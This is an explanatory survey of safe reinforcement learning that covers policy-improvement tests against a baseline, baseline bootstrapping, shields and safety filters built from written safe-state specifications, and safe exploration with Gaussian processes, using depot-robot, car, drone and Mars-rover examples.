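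The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound from the reweighted rewards and approves the policy if the bound is at least F. It must not use the same data to choose a policy and test it, because among many candidates some will look good by luck. Testing even two candidates this way can double the risk of a wrong approval. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and keep the rest for a single test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

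On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the strictest version of the test needed 900 recorded episodes to approve an improvement. This fell to 400 when the algorithm considered only policies mixed with the initial policy, in proportions chosen by cross-validation. A version that relied on a statistical approximation needed as few as 50. In trials on three tasks, including one built from a large company's marketing data, Thomas and colleagues found wrong approvals in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% they had allowed. These guarantees all assume that the environment has not changed since the episodes were recorded.

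An agent can also explore this way by deploying each approved policy, recording what happens and running the test again, but the risk accumulates with each round. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of approving at least one bad policy, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, though the true risk may be lower.

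### Comparing both policies in the same environment

Another approach uses the records to build a model of the environment and a set of plausible alternatives to it. A cautious test then compares the new policy's worst plausible value with the baseline's best. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject policies that are certain to be better. For example, suppose the records leave open whether the depot will be busy or quiet. The baseline would earn 10 in a busy depot and 6 in a quiet one, while a new policy would earn 11 and 7. The test compares 7 with 10 and rejects the new policy. It would also reject the baseline compared with itself, since 6 is less than 10.

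Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies within each plausible environment M instead. Writing V(π; M) for the value of π in M, they look for the policy that maximises

min over plausible M of [V(π; M) − V(π₀; M)]

In the example, this minimum is 1. The baseline always scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0, and it is at least as good as the baseline if the true environment is in the set. The best policy may have to act at random. If one change gains 1 only in a busy depot and another gains 1 only in a quiet one, neither guarantees a gain, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

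Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for the general case is unlikely to exist. Petrik and colleagues offer a shortcut that assumes the model has no errors about the baseline's own actions. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes tries every action, the shortcut assumes the model has no errors at all.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues take the policy that does best in the estimated environment M̂, on the condition that it loses no more than a small amount ζ in any plausible one:

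maximise V(π; M̂) subject to V(π; M) ≥ V(π₀; M) − ζ for every plausible M

Their method, baseline bootstrapping, replaces this condition with a rule. If the records contain fewer than N examples of an action in some state, the new policy must take that action there exactly as often as the baseline does. It can divide the remaining probability freely among the other actions. Suppose in 1,000 visits to a state the baseline went left 600 times, right 300 times, up 90 times and down 10 times. With N = 50, the new policy must still go down 1% of the time, and it gives the other 99% to whichever of left, right and up looks best.

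They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares where the baseline's value was 0.4 and the best policy's was 0.6. They generated 100,000 sets of records and measured both the average result and the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. A method that maximised the worst plausible value did even worse, because it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. With N = 20, baseline bootstrapping was safe even in its worst runs and came close to the best policy on large datasets.

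The proof gives much less assurance than these results. For this grid, with a permitted loss of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a risk of 5%, the paper's formula gives a sufficient count of about 8.2 million examples of every action in every state. With N = 20, the theorem permits a loss far greater than 1, the most any policy could earn on this grid. A variant that may also take poorly known actions less often than the baseline has no proof of safety, yet it usually did better.

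Under this rule, the new policy also cannot take any action that the baseline never takes, because the count for that action is zero. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, describes how the estimated model disables any action without data. The real depot robot has no records of route D, so none of these methods could approve it, but the episode floor lets the robot try D on its first run.

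Better data can make ordinary learning safe. Laroche and colleagues found that 100 recorded episodes were enough when the policy that generated them acted at random. Algorithms can also need less data if they use known structure in the environment. Simão studies environments where each feature of the state depends on only a few others, so observations in one state carry over to many more. His algorithms need orders of magnitude less data than those that ignore this structure. If the operators lack an exact description of the baseline, the algorithm has to estimate it from the records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for this case.

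### Deploying several approved policies

Even after repeated rounds of approval, an agent's policy can remain close to the one it started with. In the example where the old policy took D on 10% of runs, a policy that takes D on 20% would be much easier to judge than one that always takes it. The weights would be 2 for D runs and about 0.9 for A runs, so every record would contribute to the estimate. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that the test is therefore more likely to approve policies similar to the last one deployed, and that the data those policies produce make similar policies easier to approve in the next round.

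Their remedy is to deploy several approved policies at once and divide the episodes equally among them. The algorithm trains the candidates on different random samples of the data and tests each one, correcting for the number of tests. In a small grid world, it took 16 rounds on average to approve an optimal policy, compared with 22 for a version that deployed one policy at a time. At 40 episodes per round, that is 240 fewer episodes. The algorithm found an optimal policy in all 50 trials, while the single-policy version failed in five. Wrong approvals stayed well below the permitted 5%. The advantage disappears when all the good policies are alike.

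Cohen and colleagues distinguish their definition of safety from one that requires an agent to avoid dangerous states. They judge a whole policy by its expected reward, so a policy can meet their definition and still enter a dangerous state.

### Estimating the budget with neural networks

Methods for judging a policy on old data can also enforce a floor during learning. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies the running-total floor of Garcelon and colleagues to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy or its value. Any standard learning algorithm can propose the next policy. A separate network estimates each policy's value from all the data so far, and the agent repeats the estimate on different samples of the data to measure how much it varies. The agent then runs the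 budget test with pessimistic values and uses the baseline if the test fails.

On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the constrained learner stayed close to the baseline at first and still reached the maximum reward. The unconstrained learner fell far below the floor early on. On two simulated robots, the constrained agent met the floor most of the time. Daoudi and colleagues had to use a stricter floor in the test than the one they wanted to enforce, because neural networks tend to overestimate values. Their regret proof covers a simpler algorithm, not this one, and the results are averages over only three runs.

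### Recent work on safe policy improvement

Two papers make the approval step less wasteful. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learned policy can abstain in uncertain cases, which the baseline then handles. The algorithm tests this combined policy against the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it kept the rate of wrong approvals at or below 5%. *SNPL* (2025) handles several performance measures at once. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated score on a main goal among those that meet the requirements on every other measure with high confidence, and returns the baseline if there are none. It adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, which limits how much the choice can overfit the dataset.

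Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, question whether a reward comparison should count as a safety guarantee. Baseline bootstrapping guarantees only that the new policy is about as good as a baseline that people assume is safe. They therefore ask the operators for lists of unsafe states and target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. Their algorithm uses the records to calculate a worst-case probability that the agent will reach a target without entering an unsafe state. It removes the actions for which this probability is too low and applies baseline bootstrapping to the rest. On four benchmarks, this prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case reward, especially when data were scarce.

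## How does a written set of safe states limit an agent's actions?

The lists of unsafe states that Galesloot and colleagues ask for are a simple intent specification. Software uses such a specification to work out which actions keep the agent inside the safe set. The agent may then take any of those actions, however little reward they bring.

### Four ways to write one rule

The depot robot must never enter the staff-only area, which in this example is the part of the floor more than 30 metres from the loading door. The robot's distance from that door is x.

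| Form | The rule for the depot robot |
|---|---|
| Range on a physical variable | x ≤ 30 |
| Yes-or-no test on states | "No" if the floor plan marks the robot's position as staff-only, otherwise "yes" |
| Yes-or-no test on state-action pairs | "No" if the action would carry the robot from its present position into the staff-only area, otherwise "yes" |
| Temporal logic | G(¬staff), meaning "at every step, the robot is not in the staff-only area" |

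Ranges suit quantities that sensors measure. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) write each limit as a function of the state, and a state belongs to the safe set if every function is zero or negative. Here the function is g(s) = x − 30, and its value also shows how close the robot is to breaking the rule.

A yes-or-no test can cover conditions that are awkward to express as ranges. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that the engineer supplies a function the agent can use to check whether any state is safe. In their simulated tasks, a violation occurs when a walking robot falls over or a running one touches the ground with its head. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, apply the test to each pair of state and action, so whoever writes the test must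 already know where each action leads.

Temporal logic can express rules about sequences of states. Its main symbols are G for "always", X for "at the next step" and F for "eventually". Suppose that the depot robot must be stationary one step after a person appears in its path:

G(person → X stopped)

Whether a moving robot is breaking this rule depends on what happened a step earlier, so no list of positions and speeds can capture it. In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) handle this with a monitor, a small automaton that records the relevant part of the past. For this rule, the monitor needs only three conditions: "nothing pending", "must be stationary now" and "violated". Engineers then treat the robot's state and the monitor's condition as one enlarged state. The rule bans every enlarged state in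 which the monitor shows "violated", and the remaining enlarged states form the safe set.

A written set of safe states can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property, because a robot that has not delivered yet might still do so. Adding a deadline, such as 30 minutes, turns it into a safety property.

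Goodall and colleagues prefer such rules to a limit on discounted cost, because a policy can satisfy that limit by postponing its violations. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a collision 50 steps from now counts about 0.5% as much as one now. They instead seek the policy with the highest value among those that obey the rule with probability at least 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 requires the policy to obey the rule with probability 1.

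### Why a ban on listed states is not enough

A car moving at full speed just short of a wall is still in a permitted state, but it cannot avoid the crash. Hao and colleagues use a braking problem like this, where the state is the distance to an obstacle, d, and the speed, v. At each step the car travels a distance equal to its current speed, and then its speed changes. The safe set contains every state with d ≥ 0.

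Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top speed is 3 and that the driver can brake, hold or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. A car with d = 5 and v = 3 is in the safe set. If it brakes as hard as it can, it passes through the following states:

(5, 3) → (2, 2) → (0, 1) → (−1, 0)

It hits the wall on the third step. From a distance of 6, the same car would stop exactly at the wall.

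A state in the safe set is recoverable if, starting from it, some policy can keep the agent in the safe set forever. The state (6, 3) is recoverable and (5, 3) is not. Names for the set of all recoverable states include "winning region" in game theory and "maximal controlled-invariant safe set" in control engineering.

To find the recoverable states, software works backwards from the violations. Let R₀ be the safe set. Each round keeps only the states from which at least one action is sure to lead to a state that survived the previous round:

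Rₖ₊₁ = {s in Rₖ : some action in s leads only to states in Rₖ}

The calculation ends when a round removes nothing. For the car, the table gives the shortest distance that survives at each speed.

| Speed | Safe set | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the states from which the car hits the wall on its next step. Round 2 removes (4, 3), for example, because even braking leads to (1, 2), which round 1 removed. Round 3 removes (5, 3), and round 4 removes no states. The last column contains the stopping distances, which nobody had to write into the specification.

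Average-cost methods can fail to enforce this boundary. Hao and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on their braking problem from the same 15 starting states. Three of the four existing algorithms, all designed for constrained problems, violated the stopping condition from at least one starting state. The fourth satisfied it from all 15, but its costs averaged 39% above the optimum, compared with about 1% for their proposed algorithm, which estimates the risk of future violations.

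### How far ahead must the agent look?

Thomas, Luo and Ma ask the engineer to list only the violations, because identifying irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system behaves. Their agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to look ahead. This can work only if trouble comes soon enough to see, so they assume that there is a number H* with the following property:

from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H* actions leads to a violation within H* steps

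In the car example, H* is 3, the number of steps needed to stop from top speed. An agent that considers every possible sequence of three actions will therefore recognise every irrecoverable state.

The assumption fails when the consequences of a mistake can take arbitrarily long to appear. Even a fixed delay can be too long in practice. For example, the depot's operators might forbid the robot to run out of power in a corridor. An hour before its battery dies, the robot might pass the last point from which it can reach its charger. Looking ten steps ahead from there would not show the battery dying. Looking much further ahead with a learned model is unreliable, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and the errors build up.

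In their experiments, Thomas, Luo and Ma set the horizon at ten steps, which had worked slightly better than five. They used the model to train the agent with a large penalty for predicted violations. On four simulated robots, the agent earned as much reward as other safe learning methods that had no model, or more, with far fewer violations. It still committed some violations because it had to learn the model during training. The main definitions and proofs also assume that each action has only one possible outcome.

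### How a shield works

If engineers have a reliable model, they can do the backward calculation before the agent first acts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*, calls the result a shield. Roboticists usually call it a safety filter. Building and using a shield takes four steps.

1. Engineers model the environment by listing its states, the available actions and every state that each action might lead to. They can leave out whatever has no bearing on safety, such as the air temperature or a drone's destination.
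2. They translate the specification into a set of unsafe states in the model, adding a monitor if the rule is about sequences.
3. Software finds the recoverable states and then, for each of them, the allowed actions:

   A(s) = {a : every state that a might lead to from s is recoverable}

4. While the agent runs, the shield observes the current state s and lets through only actions in A(s).

Suppose the car has d = 7 and v = 2. Its next distance will be 5 whichever action it takes. Braking brings it to speed 1 and holding keeps it at speed 2, and it can recover from either speed at that distance. Accelerating would bring it to speed 3, which requires a distance of at least 6, so the shield allows braking and holding but blocks accelerating.

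A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the agent receives the list A(s) and picks from it. Several standard algorithms have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces any proposal that is not in A(s). Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing agent, but when the shield replaces an action, the agent should credit the reward to the replacement. Otherwise, it will wrongly attribute the reward to the forbidden action it proposed.

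The engineers also have to plan for the agent entering a state outside the recoverable set, which might happen if the model is wrong. The shield then has no action it can allow, so it needs a fallback, such as braking or landing. If the starting state is irrecoverable, no shield can satisfy the specification, and the practical solution is to relax the requirement.

None of these steps uses the reward. The depot robot may take route D on every run for a year, even if D earns no reward, because D stays within the permitted areas, and the car may stand still all day. Könighofer and colleagues call this permissiveness, meaning that the agent behaves as though there were no shield as long as it proposes only safe actions.

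### Absolute guarantees and guarantees with a stated probability

Each of the car's actions had one certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, engineers can obtain an absolute guarantee by treating the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid, where a southwest wind may push the drone diagonally. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind might carry it into the building either way. The cell is therefore irrecoverable, even if the wind is usually light. Finding the irrecoverable states takes time proportional to the size of the model.

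This standard can be too strict to use. A drone may have no way to rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very erratically, and every sensor fails occasionally. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk that follows from it is small enough. Let q(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

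q(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, h − 1), summed over next states s′

The shield allows action a if the sum for a in this formula is at most a threshold ε. The limit of h steps matters because small risks accumulate. With an unavoidable risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of an accident within 1,000 steps is 63%, and over an unlimited period an accident is certain. Engineers might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

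The shield applies the threshold to each decision separately, on the assumption that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues show that the total risk can therefore exceed the specified limit. Suppose that an agent makes four decisions in a row. Action A is always safe, action B leads to an accident with probability 0.1, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1. The shield allows B at every decision, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B all four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

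A shield could avoid this by tracking the risks the agent has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. It could also forbid B, but in many environments that would leave the agent with no allowed actions. Operators who want a limit on the risk of a whole run therefore can't simply set ε to that limit.

The kind of guarantee also depends on the model. Goodall and colleagues explain that an exact model of the safety-relevant behaviour supports absolute or probabilistic guarantees, while a deliberately pessimistic model supports worst-case guarantees. If engineers have to estimate the model from data, the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

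Könighofer and colleagues compared several values of the threshold ε in a simulation where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε = 0, it went all the way round and ended with a lower reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The drone also learned faster and earned more reward with the two shields that tolerated some risk than with no shield or the strictest one.

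### What a shield costs

The review lists computation as one of the main drawbacks. Even after engineers remove everything irrelevant to safety, a realistic model may have far more than the billions of states that the best methods can handle. Continuous quantities such as speed and position make the calculation harder, and if the agent cannot observe its exact state, the shield may have to forbid some safe actions. With several agents acting independently, most of the underlying verification problems have no general solution. Researchers first applied shields to learning agents in 2018, mostly in computer games, and have only recently begun to use them for robots and autonomous driving.

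The other main drawback is that a shield's guarantee is absolute only within the model. The shield can prevent every state that the model labels as a collision, but the agent can still hit an obstacle that its camera fails to recognise.

A shield can help or hinder learning. An agent that spends no time on crashes collects more useful experience. In another of the review's simulations, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone, which the shield treated as an attacker, flew nearby. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one, which eventually reached a similar reward after many collisions. But an agent can also learn something general about its task from unsafe states, and a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering the best policy.

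### Can a shielded agent still learn the best policy?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI) proves that a perfect shield does not reduce the reward an agent can eventually reach. A perfect shield replaces every action outside A(s) with one inside it and leaves actions already in A(s) unchanged. The proof treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent's behaviour in this altered environment is safe whatever actions it proposes. The agent can also reproduce any safe policy, because the shield does not change safe actions. The best policy in the altered environment therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original one.

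Engineers can build the shield once, without reference to any task, and then train an agent behind it with an ordinary learning algorithm. They must keep the shield in place after training, because the agent may have learned to propose unsafe actions that the shield corrects.

The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy, which may earn much less than the best policy overall. For the depot robot, a shield rules out route B, so the robot loses that route's reward of 14 even when the theorem holds. The theorem assumes that the environment does not change, that every episode starts in a recoverable state, and that the learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary Markov decision process. It does not cover how long learning takes.

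Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in another. The car's state had more than 40 dimensions, but the exact backward calculation is practical only up to about six dimensions, so they trained a neural network to estimate which states were recoverable and a fallback policy to get out of danger. A shield that relied on the network's estimates allowed some violations, but two standard algorithms without a shield produced more.

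Another version ran the stopping-distance test with a simulation instead of a table. It simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop. Across five training runs, it produced no violations in either task, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unshielded algorithms. The agent also learned much faster on the circle task, because without a shield, high speed near a wall leads to many crashes. The method requires a simulator good enough to predict whether the car will stop.

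### How replacing actions distorts learning

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They find a problem they call action aliasing, in which many proposed actions lead to the same executed action and therefore the same reward.

Suppose that the shield allows accelerations up to 2 and that the best acceleration is 1. An agent that proposes anything from 3 to 9 will accelerate at 2, so the value is the same across that range. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating how the value changes with the action and moving the action toward higher value. If the agent proposes 5, small changes to the proposal don't change the value, so such an algorithm has no basis for lowering it, although 1 would earn more. This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues,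 because the best policy still exists even though the algorithm may never find it.

Designers can treat the shield as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy so that the agent calculates how the shield will change each proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable value, and show that they produce identical updates for some algorithms with randomised policies. For deterministic policies, building the shield into the policy makes aliasing worse, because the calculated effect of changing an unsafe proposal is exactly zero in the direction that matters. When the shield is part of the environment, the agent has to learn from data that such changes have no effect, and errors in its estimate may leave a large enough gradient to follow.

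They compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. With a deterministic policy, the two designs performed about equally on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, the agent did clearly better with the shield in the environment, and some training runs with the shield in the policy never converged.

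The usual remedy is to subtract a small penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. In the example, proposals of 3, 5 and 9 would incur penalties in the ratio 1 : 9 : 49, so the agent again has a reason to propose less. The penalty is meant only to help learning, since the shield still guarantees safety. With corrections of this kind, the design with the shield in the policy matched or outperformed the other on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. On the obstacle task, however, the corrections slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm with a randomised policy.

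Cai and colleagues also replace unsafe actions with the nearest safe one, while a separate learner proposes the action with the highest expected reward. Their system records the action actually carried out and uses only permitted actions to estimate the value of the next state. On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per game, its normalised mean score was 3.02, 45% higher than that of earlier methods that also combined recorded data with new experience. They also report stronger safety and higher returns than representative safe learning algorithms.

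The Atari score is weak evidence for the shield because the system also introduced new schedules for mixing old and new data. The score also measures success at the games. The method takes its yes-or-no test as given and does no backward calculation. In the car example, a test that rejected only actions that would immediately hit the wall would allow the car to accelerate at d = 7 and v = 2. The car would then be at d = 5 and v = 3, where the shield could no longer prevent a crash.

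## How does an agent explore when it does not yet know which states are safe?

To build a shield, engineers need to know which states are acceptable and where each action leads, but often they know only one of these. Suppose the depot's operators forbid the robot to drive where the floor's grip is below a certain level, but nobody has measured the grip everywhere. The intent specification is complete, because it sets a threshold on something the robot can measure, but the safe set is unknown. Or suppose the operators have marked the staff-only area exactly on a map, but the robot hasn't yet learned how far it slides when it brakes. It then has the safe set but must still learn the effects of its actions.

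The agent has to use what it learns in the places it has visited to judge those it hasn't. If a floor's grip could drop from perfect to zero within a centimetre, the agent could not use its measurements to predict the grip just ahead. Researchers therefore assume the unknown quantity changes gradually, and they start the agent somewhere safe.

### Working outwards from a safe start

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a line of cells and moves one cell at a time. Each cell has a safety value and is safe if that value is at least 0. The value changes by at most 0.4 from one cell to the next. For now, the agent's readings of these values are exact.

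| Reading | Lowest possible value in the cells ahead | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at cell 0 | 0.6 at cell 1, 0.2 at cell 2, −0.2 at cell 3 | Cells 1 and 2 |
| 0.9 at cell 2 | 0.5 at cell 3, 0.1 at cell 4, −0.3 at cell 5 | Cells 3 and 4 |
| 0.3 at cell 4 | −0.1 at cell 5 | None |

Exploration stops at cell 4. Cell 5 may well be safe, since its value could be anything from −0.1 to 0.7, but the agent could only find out by entering it. Going back to measure cell 3 would not help. Because cell 4 has a value of 0.3, cell 3 can have at most 0.7, and even that value would allow −0.1 at cell 5.

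*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It applies to environments with a finite number of states. The agent knows which state each action leads to, but not each state's safety value g(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h.

Real readings are noisy, so the algorithm models g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any readings, the distribution expresses how much g might vary and how closely the values of nearby states should agree. Each reading narrows it. At any point, it gives every state an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near the measured states and larger further away. The agent works with the interval

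μ(s) ± √β · σ(s)

where a larger β means more caution. Let l(s) be the lower end of this interval and L the most that g can change per unit of distance. A state s counts as certified if some state s′ that the agent has already cleared satisfies

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

In the line of cells, suppose noise leaves a margin of 0.15 around the reading at cell 2. The lower end is then 0.75, which is high enough to certify cell 3 but not cell 4. More readings at cell 2 would shrink the margin.

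An agent can still get stuck in a certified state, just as Moldovan and Abbeel's R-max explorer got stuck in pits. SafeMDP therefore clears a certified state for entry only if the agent can reach it in one step from the states already cleared and can return to them through certified states. This is stricter than requiring the state to be recoverable, because the bottom of a pit is recoverable if the agent can stay there safely forever, even if it cannot get out.

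Exploration then repeats these steps:

1. The agent updates the Gaussian process and works out which states it can certify and which of those it can clear.
2. Among the cleared states, it finds those where a reading at the upper end of the interval would certify something new. Turchetta and colleagues call them expanders.
3. It picks the expander with the widest interval, travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading.
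4. It stops when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. With the same probability, after a limited number of readings the cleared set satisfies

R(ε) ⊆ cleared set ⊆ R(0)

R(ε) is the set of states that an agent could clear, step by step, if it knew the safety values of the cleared states to within ε. R(0) is the set it could clear if it knew those values exactly. In the line of cells, R(0) is cells 0 to 4, and no agent relying on the same assumptions could safely clear more. The number of readings that is sufficient increases with the size of R(0) and with 1/ε², and it is higher if g can change quickly.

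SafeMDP can start from a single safe state, provided that some action leads back to it. Unlike the methods built on a reward floor, it needs no baseline policy.

### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height maps of the Martian surface made from satellite images. A rover there has to judge the terrain for itself because signals to and from Earth take too long. The real rover they modelled could travel 20 metres between instructions and climb slopes of up to 30°. They set the threshold at 25° to leave a margin, so the rover could climb at most 0.47 metres when moving to the next one-metre square. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since the rover could go down slopes it could not climb.

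The test area measured 120 by 70 metres and contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each explorer ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| SafeMDP without the requirement to return | Soon reached a square with no safe path to its next target |
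| SafeMDP without the slope threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover therefore needed both the threshold and the requirement to return.

The settings were much less cautious than the theorem demands, however. The theorem sets

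β = 2B + 300 · I · log³(t/δ)

where B limits how irregular g can be, t is the number of readings, and I measures how much those readings could reveal about g. Even if I were only 1, the hundredth reading with δ = 0.05 would require an interval of about 360 standard deviations on each side. No rover could certify anything with intervals that wide. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. This aims for safety at each round separately and not over the whole run. They also used the intervals alone to decide which moves were safe, and used L only to find expanders. The experiment supports the method as a practical tool, but the 1 − δ guarantee did not apply to it.

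### Why some safe regions stay out of reach

Suppose that cell 5 has a value of −0.1, cell 6 has 0.3, and cells 7 to 20 are all comfortably safe. The agent will never explore those cells, because it would have to pass through cell 5. Jumping over cell 5 would not help. The reading at cell 4 guarantees only that cell 6 has a value of at least −0.5, so the agent could not certify that cell 6 is safe.

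A region can also be out of reach when the cells in between are safe. If cell 5 had a value of 0.2, the agent would still stop at cell 4, because it cannot distinguish this case from the dangerous one. If the operators knew that the value changes by at most 0.3 per cell, the reading of 0.3 at cell 4 would guarantee a value of at least 0 at cell 5, and the agent could go on. Otherwise, the agent can explore the region only if someone certifies it by other means and starts the agent there.

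### When should the agent stop mapping and start earning?

SafeMDP has no reward to maximise. It maps the safe area, whether or not the area contains anything useful. An agent with a task has to decide how much of the safe area it needs to map, because it might have collected more reward by using those steps on the task.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) proposes SNO-MDP, an algorithm with two phases. It first expands the cleared set, as SafeMDP does, and then looks for the most rewarding policy inside that set. The agent must also learn the rewards, which it models with a second Gaussian process. In the second phase, it judges each state by its highest plausible reward, as Conservative UCB judges an arm. This optimism can't cause an accident because the agent stays in the cleared set.

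Estimating safety accurately everywhere can take a very large number of steps, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The agent treats every state that might still be safe as safe. It assigns the highest plausible reward to states outside the cleared set and the lowest plausible reward to states inside it, then computes the best policy under these assumptions. If that policy never leaves the cleared set, further mapping of safety can't increase the reward, so the agent stops mapping and starts maximizing reward.

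Suppose the agent has found a cell to be safe, with a reward of at least 5 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying there forever is worth at least 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. If no cell outside the known safe set could give more than 4 per step, expanding the set could yield at most 40, so the agent stops exploring. If some cell outside might give 8, it could be worth up to 80, so the agent continues.

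The test is hard to pass because it counts every state whose safety is uncertain as safe. A second version weights the value of each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe, so the agent stops sooner. This version has no proof of near-optimal reward, but neither version affects safety.

Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. The scores are fractions of what an agent could earn if it knew all the rewards and safety values from the start.

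| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with the probability-weighted stopping test | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with the original stopping test | 0.78 |
| An earlier method that pursues reward while expanding | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action, so their scores differed only because of how the agents spent their time. Most of SNO-MDP's advantage came from stopping early. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP scored lower than the earlier method.

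The agent's reward is guaranteed to be near-optimal only relative to the best policy within the set of states it could safely learn about. If the cells with the highest reward lie beyond cell 5, the agent can meet this guarantee without ever finding them.

### Faster calculations at the price of more readings

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so an update with twice as many readings takes eight times as long. This is a serious drawback for a rover with a small on-board computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the structure of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average.

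The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm estimates a state's safety value by averaging all readings taken within a fixed distance λ of it. It stores only a few running totals for each state, and a new reading changes only the totals of states within λ, so the update time does not grow with the number of readings. The theory assumes a known limit L on how fast safety and reward vary, but not the further regularity condition that Gaussian process methods rely on.

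The drawback is that readings from up to λ away may differ from the true value by as much as Lλ, and taking more of them doesn't remove this error. In the line of cells, averaging over one cell in each direction gives a margin of at least 0.4. Even if endless readings around cell 0 averaged 1.0, the lower bound there would be no higher than 0.6. A bound of 0.6 would certify cell 1 but not cell 2, which a single exact reading certified before.

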